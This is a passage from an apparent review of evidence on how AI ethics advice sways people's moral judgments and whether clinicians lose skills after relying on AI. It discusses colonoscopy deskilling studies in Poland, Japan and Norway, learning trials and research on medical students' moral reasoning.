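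The third study compared feedback from the fake AI with feedback from fake "expert psychologists". People who got no feedback chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 40% of the time. People told by the AI that they valued life expectancy chose that patient 45% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance, and people told the same thing by the psychologists did so 60% of the time. So the Duke studies provide better evidence that people follow experts than that they follow AI. They also tested feedback about a person's own values, whereas an AI ethics adviser recommends what to do.

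*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment, also on kidney allocation. Online workers saw either no recommendation, recommendations from an AI with values like their own, or recommendations from an AI with different values. The AI with different values had the larger overall effect on their decisions. An adviser who shares someone's values will usually recommend what they were going to do anyway, so it has fewer chances to change their decisions.

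### Three months with a robot adviser

The most realistic experiment took place in a military course. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US cadets, average age 19, who worked for three months in a simulated command centre. The team randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot adviser and 21 to a human adviser. Both advisers did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

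At the end, each cadet faced a wartime dilemma with five possible answers:

| Answer | Soldiers | Civilians | Total deaths (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

The cadets first answered alone. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which points to answer 5, and answered again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which points to answer 1, and the cadets answered a third time.

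After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. The median answer went from 2 to 3 and back to 2. Robot and human advisers had similar effects at each step, but with only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

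The cadets' explanations show that few of them thought they were obeying, as at most 8% at either stage amounted to "I did what the adviser said". In the robot group, the number who mentioned minimising deaths fell from 20 after the first advice to 9 after the second, while the number who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 14 to 24. Some rejected the robot outright, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others compromised. One moved towards the lowest death toll but chose "the next best option", because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

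Tossell and colleagues call the return to earlier answers a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after a temporary influence. But cadets may simply have followed the most recent advice. Most had started out closer to protecting civilians, and the advice to protect civilians always came last, so both explanations predict much the same final answers. Nineteen cadets finished with an answer more protective of civilians than their original one, and only one finished with a less protective answer, which suggests that the last advice had an effect of its own.

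The first measurement came after the three months, so nobody knows whether working with the robot had already changed how the cadets judged such cases. There was no group without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked the same question three times. The study also used only one dilemma. It shows that the advice influenced the cadets, but it can't show that they lost any skill, because it measured which answer they preferred and not how well they could work one out.

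### The missing experiment with clinicians

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports the closest experiment with clinicians. Thirty-two anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna, 21 of them still in specialist training, assessed 59 critically ill patients on ordinary wards for admission to intensive care. They had help from what they were told were two independent AI systems. Deciding who gets an intensive care bed is an ethical question when there are too few, but the researchers presented the task as a clinical one. The doctors judged how much each patient needed a bed and were not asked to weigh patients' claims against each other.

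It is hard to predict how clinicians would respond to advice on an ethical dilemma. They have more experience than online volunteers, and they know they will have to defend the decision to a family. But they also have less time than study participants, and they often follow wrong advice even on medical facts. The cadets are the best available stand-in, because they knew their adviser and were training for a profession that involves life-and-death decisions. However, they were 19, and the decision they faced was hypothetical.

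### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports on research led by Jim Everett at the University of Kent, in which participants preferred human advisers to AI ones even when the advice was identical. They were especially wary of AI that based its advice on overall consequences. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with the AI in future.

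This reluctance shrinks when people can read the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 imitate the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in answering 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column. In a pilot study, members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy compared his answers with GPT-4's without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases.

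The main experiment randomly divided 642 members of the public into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. The second group read the expert's and the AI's answers, labeled by source, and preferred the AI's for 46.8%. The third read both without labels and preferred the AI's for 53.7%.

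The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the question changed. The first group said whom they would want to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the difference. The second and third groups are easier to compare because they answered the same question about the same texts. Labeling the advice as AI-written lowered the share who found it more useful by about seven percentage points. On four of the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, people liked the AI less after reading its answer. On these questions, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

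The Kent research and this experiment are compatible, because people can distrust AI advisers in general and still think well of a particular piece of advice. Their distrust seems to offer little protection against being swayed. The trolley advice still influenced people who were told it came from an AI, and cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers as often as those with a human one, even though several said they did not trust the robot's morals. The Duke studies are an exception, but their participants heard only a one-sentence assessment with no argument.

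In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people trusted an AI's moral verdict more, and were more willing to act on it, when it matched what they already believed. A doctor who has already decided against the tube may mistake a chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

### When changing one's mind is good judgment

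None of these experiments had a right answer to compare judgments with, so they cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were judging worse. Someone who never changes their mind after hearing a good argument has poor judgment. Advice can also do more for a doctor than for a participant in a trolley experiment. The participant already has every relevant fact, so the advice can only add an argument, most likely one they have heard before. A doctor may have overlooked a treatable cause or a relative who should have been asked, and advice can point that out.

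How much advice should change a person's moral judgment depends on what it adds. Anyone who has thought about the trolley problem knows there are serious arguments on both sides, so reading one of them should not change their view much. Yet people's judgments shifted toward whichever side ChatGPT argued for. If the dilemma has a right answer, some of them moved away from it. Hearing both sides should be less misleading. The 14 cadets who settled on a new answer after receiving opposing advice may have thought the dilemma through, or they may have been swayed by whichever advice came last.

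One doctor might decide against a feeding tube because a chatbot's question led her to talk to the family again. Another might do so after reading a confident paragraph against tubes, and would have accepted an equally confident paragraph in favour. Any of these experiments would record both decisions as changed answers.

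## Do clinicians lose skills after working with AI?

After their clinics started using AI, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, but studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. All three studies are about colonoscopy, and researchers have hardly looked at other kinds of clinical work.

The experiments on wrong advice tested clinicians while they could see the AI's advice, but finding out whether they have lost a skill requires testing them without AI.

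### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can remove them before they do. Detection software analyses the live video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of how well doctors do this job is

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer / all colonoscopies

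The rate matters to patients because an adenoma the doctor misses stays in the bowel. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination, or die of it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. The study compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. It excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

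The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The detection rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

If the patients in the two periods were alike, about six in every 100 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. The missed adenomas may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the change as before (0.063 against 0.062), and eight cancers against six. But these lesions are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

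### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The study randomly assigned which days in the second period had AI, but this allows a fair comparison only between days with and without AI in that period, not between the two periods.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors' total workload probably rose by less than that, since they were no longer doing screening examinations, which the study did not count. They may still have been working faster, but the team had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

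The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The team adjusted for both, but it grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over. It also did not know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

The results on AI days also suggest that something besides skill had changed. With the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points, so even doctors whose unaided rate had fallen to 22.4% should have reached about 30% with AI. Fewer adenomas among the patients, or a faster pace of work, would have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.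 The software may also have helped less than in the trials, which is common in routine practice, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers. Results with the software seem three points better than on days without AI in the same period, but three points worse than in the autumn. If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit.

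The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, including a drop of 12 percentage points from 39.7% at one of them. Part of this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression explains the large falls at these two centres more easily than the fact that rates fell at all four, unless all four had an unusually good autumn by chance.

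Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box around anything suspicious might look a little less carefully on a day without AI, because she half expects the box. She could still recognise an adenoma as well as ever, and would probably soon look carefully again if the software were removed for good. A doctor who had lost the skill would miss more adenomas even when looking carefully.

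Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI systems become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to work without them, an explanation closer to a lapse of attention than to forgetting. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. While it lasts, a lapse of attention harms patients as much as a loss of skill does, but the doctor may only need to know that nobody else is checking, whereas lost skill requires retraining.

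### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The team matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

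The team classed doctors who had found an adenoma in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced as "high detectors" and the rest as "low detectors". It then kept a running tally of each group's results over the three years. Both groups improved in rooms with AI. In rooms without it, the high detectors kept improving and the low detectors showed no significant change.

This result is hard to reconcile with rapid deskilling, since the Japanese doctors, like the Polish ones, went on using AI for part of their work. But Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, while Okumura and colleagues looked for a trend over three years. Both results could occur if doctors got worse at first and recovered within a year. Ordinary practice could also have improved the doctors' skills over three years and hidden a loss, and the centre had no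 group working entirely without AI for comparison.

In a letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), researchers pointed out that doctors in the rooms without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. They suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a problem with how doctors work while the AI is on, not a loss of skill. Alternatively, the patients may have differed, since the study was not randomised and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma.

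### A follow-up in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing so far to an AI-off test in medicine. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

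The team calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) that was 5 millimetres or larger. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it needs no laboratory analysis.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to AI than before getting it. The 36.3% in the table overstates the inexperienced doctors' lasting gain, mostly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of that group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the team adjusted for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared.

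Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to the timing of the measurements. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A decline that appears only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI would be temporary. A temporary decline is also what one would expect if the Polish doctors had become less attentive on days without AI, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas.

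The Norwegian study still can't rule out a real loss. Its result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no significant difference to those doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, over a year or more, ordinary learning could have masked a decline. Four of the seven inexperienced doctors and three of the six experienced ones found polyps in a smaller share of patients after AI than before, but some did so few colonoscopies that their individual figures mean little.

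The Polish study is therefore a reason to watch for deskilling, but the evidence that experienced doctors lose the skill itself is weak. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence on the subject, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had already appeared. Sánchez grades the Polish finding as a "signal", the review's label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

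### Doctors who are still learning

Trainees face a different risk, never-skilling, which means not learning the skill in the first place. Pedersen and colleagues expected the inexperienced doctors to keep some of what they gained with AI but found no sign of this. Having the software mark polyps doesn't seem to have taught them to find polyps unaided.

Other results for trainees concern their work while the AI is on. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of patients with AI and 27.2% without it. The sample was small, and the difference reflects the software's help rather than what the trainees had learned.

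No published study appears to have followed doctors training with and without AI over several months, then tested both groups without it. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the software, and there was no comparison group training without it. Without the software, they might have improved more, or not at all.

### Evidence from outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have run randomised trials of learning with AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes one in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, asked 52 software engineers to carry out a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions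 about diagnosing errors in code.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the engineers didn't save a significant amount of time by using AI either. But those who used it to understand the task kept more of what they learned than those who had it do the work, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such trials. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

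The trial is evidence about never-skilling, because the engineers were learning a programming library they hadn't used before. It doesn't show that engineers forget what they already know.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans, testing skills they had mostly learned at school. In the first two, people solved problems with fractions, and in the third they answered questions about short texts. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. They measured giving up by how often people skipped a problem.

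| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI did worse in all three experiments. The first experiment exaggerates the gap because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. The second experiment used a short test before the practice to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipped problems could have been chance.

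How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but people weren't randomly assigned to them, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

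People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill probably doesn't explain the result. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems while many of the others copied solutions, and losing access to easy answers probably put some people off trying. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working unaided feels harder than before. This resembles the lapse of attention that may have affected the Polish doctors. But the participants got the same pay whether or not they tried, while an endoscopist examining a patient has much stronger reasons to persist. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect may not last even a day.

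The best example of skill loss over years is older than today's AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is deskilling in the strict sense, and it took far longer than the three months of the Polish study.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while they studied scored higher on a later test without it. Studying raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A gain remained when the researchers excluded students who had broken the test's rules, and a smaller gain remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects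 on Skill Formation*, the students who gained were mainly those who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had AI.

The students and the software engineers were both learning something new, but the trials had opposite results, which may be because the tasks differed. A student reading about a topic can use an AI as a tutor, while an engineer with code to finish can let it do the job. Clinicians are usually in the engineer's position, because they have to make a decision about a patient and have little time to study.

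### How worried clinicians are

Lenharo reports that in a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In the AMA survey from early 2026, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those with less than ten years in practice were more concerned than their more experienced colleagues.

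The surveys measured concern about losing skills without testing anyone's skills. Clinicians also have difficulty judging whether their own skills have declined. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma, for example, usually finds out years later, if at all. Even the students who learned more with AI did not rate their own knowledge higher. The younger physicians may still have more reason to worry than older ones, because the trials that found the clearest harm tested people who were learning something for the first time.

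## Does the evidence on clinical skills apply to moral judgment?

The Polish, Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies all concerned a visual skill that doctors practise every week, so their results may not apply to moral judgment. Two 2026 articles make broader claims about deskilling, but neither has data on ethics. Ranisch and Salloch, in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, treat the Polish result as evidence that AI may already be deskilling physicians and expect the effect to grow as AI systems act more independently. *Deskilling dilemma* lists a decline in ethical sensitivity and judgment as another result of relying too much on technology.

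The step from clinical skill to moral skill needs three premises:

1. Clinicians keep up their moral judgment by practising it.
2. Asking an AI for ethical advice reduces that practice.
3. Nothing else makes up for the reduction.

If all three premises hold, clinicians who rely on an AI ethics adviser will gradually become worse at judging cases without it. Nobody has tested the premises directly with AI, but older research on medical students and on human ethics consultation helps to assess them.

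### Does practice keep up moral judgment?

Seeing patients does not seem to be enough to improve medical students' ethical reasoning. Four studies found no lasting gain, and in three of them some of the more advanced students scored lower than their juniors. None of the four studies involved AI.

Hren, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, tested 707 students from all six years of the medical school in Zagreb. They used the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rate and rank 12 considerations for each of five invented dilemmas. The test draws on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people first reason from personal gains and losses, then from rules and norms, and finally from ideals that everyone could share. Third-year students gave such ideals the most weight, and students in the later, clinical years gave them less. The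 researchers conclude that clinical teaching caused the decline.

Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they compared different people in each year. When the team retested 136 students after one or two years, the average score hardly changed, going from 34.7 to 34.8 in one group and from 35.2 to 37.6 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. Students who had first reasoned mainly from ideals scored lower the second time and the others scored higher, as regression to the mean would predict. The last retests also took place in the autumn of the fourth year, when the students' fully clinical courses had only just begun, so they can't show how years on the wards affect the scores.

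Two later studies used the Moral Competence Test. In one of its two dilemmas, a doctor gives a woman with cancer a lethal dose of morphine at her request. People say whether they agree with the doctor, then rate six arguments for the decision and six against. The maximum score is 100, and people score higher if they rate the arguments by moral quality rather than by whether they agree with the side being argued. In *Exploring moral competence regression* (2024), first-year students averaged 29.4 and fifth-year students 21.9, but these were again different students.

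Nadolny, Bruns and colleagues (2024), in *Moral competency of students at a german medical school*, surveyed two year groups twice, a year apart. The average moral competency score fell from 34.7 to 33.4 among students who had just started, and from 29.8 to 27.8 among students who were beginning their third year at the first survey and took the university's main ethics course before the second. They warn that these differences may be due to chance. Murrell (2014), in *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*, found no significant difference in moral reasoning between the four years of medical school.

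The premise could still be true despite these results. Students on the wards see many ethical problems but seldom decide how to resolve them. Hren and colleagues suggest that the results may be partly due to the hierarchy of clinical work and the "hidden curriculum", meaning the attitudes that students absorb from the doctors around them. A student who watches a senior doctor order a feeding tube without phoning the family mainly practises going along with it. The tests are also narrow, as Nadolny and colleagues acknowledge, because rating arguments is only a small part of resolving a real case. A student could learn a lot about talking to the two daughters without scoring any higher.

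The results do show that clinical experience doesn't reliably raise these scores, which fits Vallor's view that people learn from practice only when they get feedback. If clinicians would have handled cases without guidance and learned little from them, they may lose less by giving those cases to an AI than the number of cases suggests. They may learn more from guided practice. *Teach for ethics in palliative care* (2020) evaluated a training programme that drew on participants' own cases, and the participants reported that they had become better at recognising ethical problems.

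None of these studies compares clinicians who still make ethical decisions with clinicians who have stopped, which a proper test of the premise would require. They do show that the scores of students who use AI might fall during medical school for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much practice would an AI adviser take away?

The Polish endoscopists each did about 39 colonoscopies with AI in the three months after its introduction, or roughly three a week. Clinicians face explicit ethical dilemmas much less often. In *Ethical Decision-Making and Clinical Ethics Support in Italian Neonatal Intensive Care Units* (2026), 74.2% of surveyed staff reported one or two ethically challenging cases a month. Staff who asked an AI about every such case would consult it three to six times in three months. Other surveys don't give a usable rate. In *The first nationwide study on facing and solving ethical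 dilemmas* (2020), 90.8% of physicians in Slovenian hospitals said they met ethical dilemmas often or very often, but they may have meant anything from daily to monthly.

With so few consultations, a rapid decline like the one in Poland is unlikely. But clinicians can easily stop practising a skill they seldom need. An endoscopist who uses AI for half of 300 examinations a year still does 150 without it, while a doctor who asks an AI about half of 18 dilemmas handles only nine without it. Doctors may also be most tempted to ask an AI about every dilemma when dilemmas are rare, because each one feels unfamiliar.

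### Small ethical choices

Clinicians make small ethical choices far more often than they face dilemmas. They decide which relative to phone first, how bluntly to describe a poor prognosis, and whether to write that a patient "refused" a scan or was frightened of it. Mussie (2026), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, describes clinical decisions in general as moral acts that depend on relationships of trust. In Mussie's research in Ethiopia, for example, staff treating drug-resistant tuberculosis adapted the treatment to their patients' circumstances. Mussie argues that AI decision support can leave a human formally in charge while the real judgment is made elsewhere. For instance, software prompts could change what clinicians regard as important, and automated triage could settle whose needs come first (Kimani 2026, *Care ethics and the transformation of care*).

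An AI that drafts notes and care plans could therefore take over more moral practice than an AI ethics adviser does. Suppose a draft for the 78-year-old woman reads "Daughter requests feeding tube, refer for placement", and the doctor signs it without considering whether a tube is right for her. A doctor who consults an adviser has at least noticed the dilemma. But Kimani and Mussie argue from ethical theory, and neither measures how often AI changes such choices.

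Clinicians may not think of using AI as handing over ethical judgment. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most commonly for ideas about possible diagnoses, and seven mentioned its help with writing documents such as certificates and reports. One trainee said that AI has no morals or ethics and that this "stays completely with us". Several thought that decisions involving a patient's values, or life and death, should not go to an AI.

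These remarks are evidence of the trainees' attitudes, not their skill. Nobody tested their ethical judgment or looked at what they typed into the chatbots, and Dreher and colleagues note that some trainees may have given the answers that seemed most acceptable. Eleven said that responsibility remains with the doctor, seven worried that AI could make doctors feel less responsible, and five said both. Three admitted that an AI's answer had come close to strongly influencing them.

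The interviews also suggest that asking an AI does not always reduce practice. Nine trainees used it to check an assessment they had already made. Clinicians who did the same with ethical dilemmas would still do most of the weighing themselves, although one of the nine admitted to just wanting confirmation.

### What might make up for lost practice

Clinicians can learn from an adviser's reasons, as in the example of the doctor who phoned the younger daughter after an AI's question. The trials of learning with AI suggest the benefit depends on whether they ask for explanations or only answers.

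The effect also depends on what help the clinician had before. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (2021), a staff survey at a US academic medical centre, 92% of the physicians who replied had encountered an ethical dilemma, but only 51% had ever requested an ethics consultation. Only about one in ten physicians replied, and those interested in ethics may have been more likely to reply. A doctor who has never had help gains a source of reasons when she starts using an AI. But she has also been weighing the reasons in every dilemma herself, so she has more practice to lose than a colleague who always consulted an ethicist.

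### Has human ethics consultation made clinicians better at ethics?

Clinicians took advice on ethical dilemmas long before chatbots existed. If advice erodes moral skill, those who often use clinical ethics consultation might show signs of it, and if they learn from advice, their skill should have improved. Researchers have hardly looked for either effect.

Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* (2019), a systematic review, found four randomised trials, all in intensive care, with a total of 1,165 patients. None of the trials reported on clinicians' ethical competence. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 48 evaluations, most of which measured how useful or satisfying people found the service. Only two assessed learning, and they relied on participants' own views of how much they had learned. In one study of ethics rounds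 (regular group discussions led by an ethicist), staff reflected better on ethical problems afterwards but didn't change their daily work.

Clinicians tend to believe that they improve by discussing cases. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (2017) reviews studies in which staff reported better moral competence after moral case deliberation, where a trained facilitator leads a group through a real case. In *Ethics rounds in the ambulance service* (2024), staff reported improvement after one session. A single session is unlikely to change a skill much, so these reports may partly reflect how much people enjoyed the discussion.

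The specialised questionnaire for moral case deliberation doesn't test skill either. One part asks staff how important 26 possible outcomes are to them. De Snoo-Trimp, Molewijk and colleagues (2020), in *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument*, gave it to staff in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands before and after a series of sessions. Developing their skill in analysing ethically difficult situations was very important to 44% of staff before the sessions and 35% afterwards. Staff might value the skill less because they felt they now had it, or because the sessions had disappointed them. De Snoo-Trimp and colleagues did not consider the changes in the ratings meaningful.

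*Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* (2026) reports that teams with a trained ethics consultant asked for consultations more often than teams without one. This finding is equally hard to interpret, because those teams may have come to depend on help, or their trained colleagues may have noticed more problems.

Human advisers may also discourage clinicians from trusting their own judgment. An ethicist interviewed in Relias Media's *Are consultants called the "ethics police?"* warns that people often give consultants moral authority they may not deserve, then stop seeing their own moral experience as legitimate. This is one practitioner's impression, but the same could happen with an AI that writes fluently and confidently.

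The comparison with AI depends on the kind of consultation. The favourable reports come mainly from group discussions in which staff do much of the reasoning themselves. Bell and colleagues describe one service that instead sent the doctor a written memorandum with an ethical analysis and an opinion. A chatbot's answer to "Should we place the tube?" is much more like the memorandum. No study appears to have tested whether receiving such memoranda makes doctors better or worse at judging cases themselves.

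### How ethical decisions differ from colonoscopies

Clinicians get little feedback on ethical decisions. Endoscopists can track how often they find a growth, but there is no similar rate for decisions about feeding tubes. If a doctor decides against a tube and the patient dies a month later, the death doesn't show whether the decision was right. The family's anger or gratitude may depend mostly on how kindly the doctor spoke to them. This lack of feedback mainly makes skill loss harder to see, but it may also make the loss worse, because a doctor whose judgment is slipping gets few signs that she needs practice.

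Many ethical cases have no agreed answer, which makes a loss of moral judgment harder to detect, because a change in a doctor's decisions doesn't show whether her judgment has improved or declined. The lack of an agreed answer may also make a loss more likely. Clinicians can rarely be sure that an AI has made a mistake in a contested case, so they could consult one for years without seeing a reason to trust it less.

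Clinicians also make ethical decisions with other people, which should make skill loss less likely. The younger daughter can object to the feeding tube, the night nurse can ask why nobody has tried feeding by hand, and the doctor has to answer them whatever the chatbot recommended. But colleagues can also hide skill loss. A doctor who no longer thinks to ask about a patient's earlier wishes will seem just as competent if the nurse always asks.

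Doctors who work alone have less of this protection. Seven of the German trainees thought that general practitioners are easier for AI to influence because they see a broad range of problems and have few colleagues to consult on the spot. One called these doctors "lone wolves" who will be more tempted to accept an answer when they have nobody to discuss it with.

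## If the advice is good, does it matter whether clinicians keep the skill?

Suppose AI ethics advisers weaken clinicians' moral judgment but give better advice than most clinicians could work out themselves. Patients might then be better off overall, and the loss might not matter much. Whether it matters depends on what clinicians still need the skill for.

### The case for letting the skill go

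On this view, a clinician's skill is a means to good care. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) similarly argues that doctors have the freedom to make their own decisions because it serves patients, so a tool that serves patients better could justifiably limit that freedom. The paper adds that today's tools are not good enough to make doctors' own decisions unnecessary.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that lost skills will matter less as AI becomes more reliable. How much they matter also depends on how long an AI failure lasts and how urgent the task is. This makes the loss of moral skill easier to accept, because a decision about a feeding tube can usually wait a day if the hospital's system is down, whereas treatment for a haemorrhage can't.

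The argument depends on the advice being better. Chatbots did well on Sokol's tests, but contested cases have no agreed answers to score against. Benzinger and colleagues point out that experts still dispute how to measure the quality of human ethics support, which makes it hard to show that AI improves on it.

### What happened to open surgery

Medicine has let skills lapse before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) cites Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States. Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in robotic surgery and laparoscopic surgery (done through small cuts with a camera) wouldn't know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

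The evidence from hernia surgery partly supports him. *Who will repair the next open inguinal hernia?* analysed groin hernia repairs across Denmark, where open repair has become rare, and found that overall results had not apparently worsened. But over the past five years, significantly more patients have needed another operation because their hernia came back after the standard open repair. In 2025, 40 departments still did this operation, and nearly half of them did fewer than 20. Lack of practice may explain the extra reoperations, but surgeons may also now reserve open repair for harder cases.

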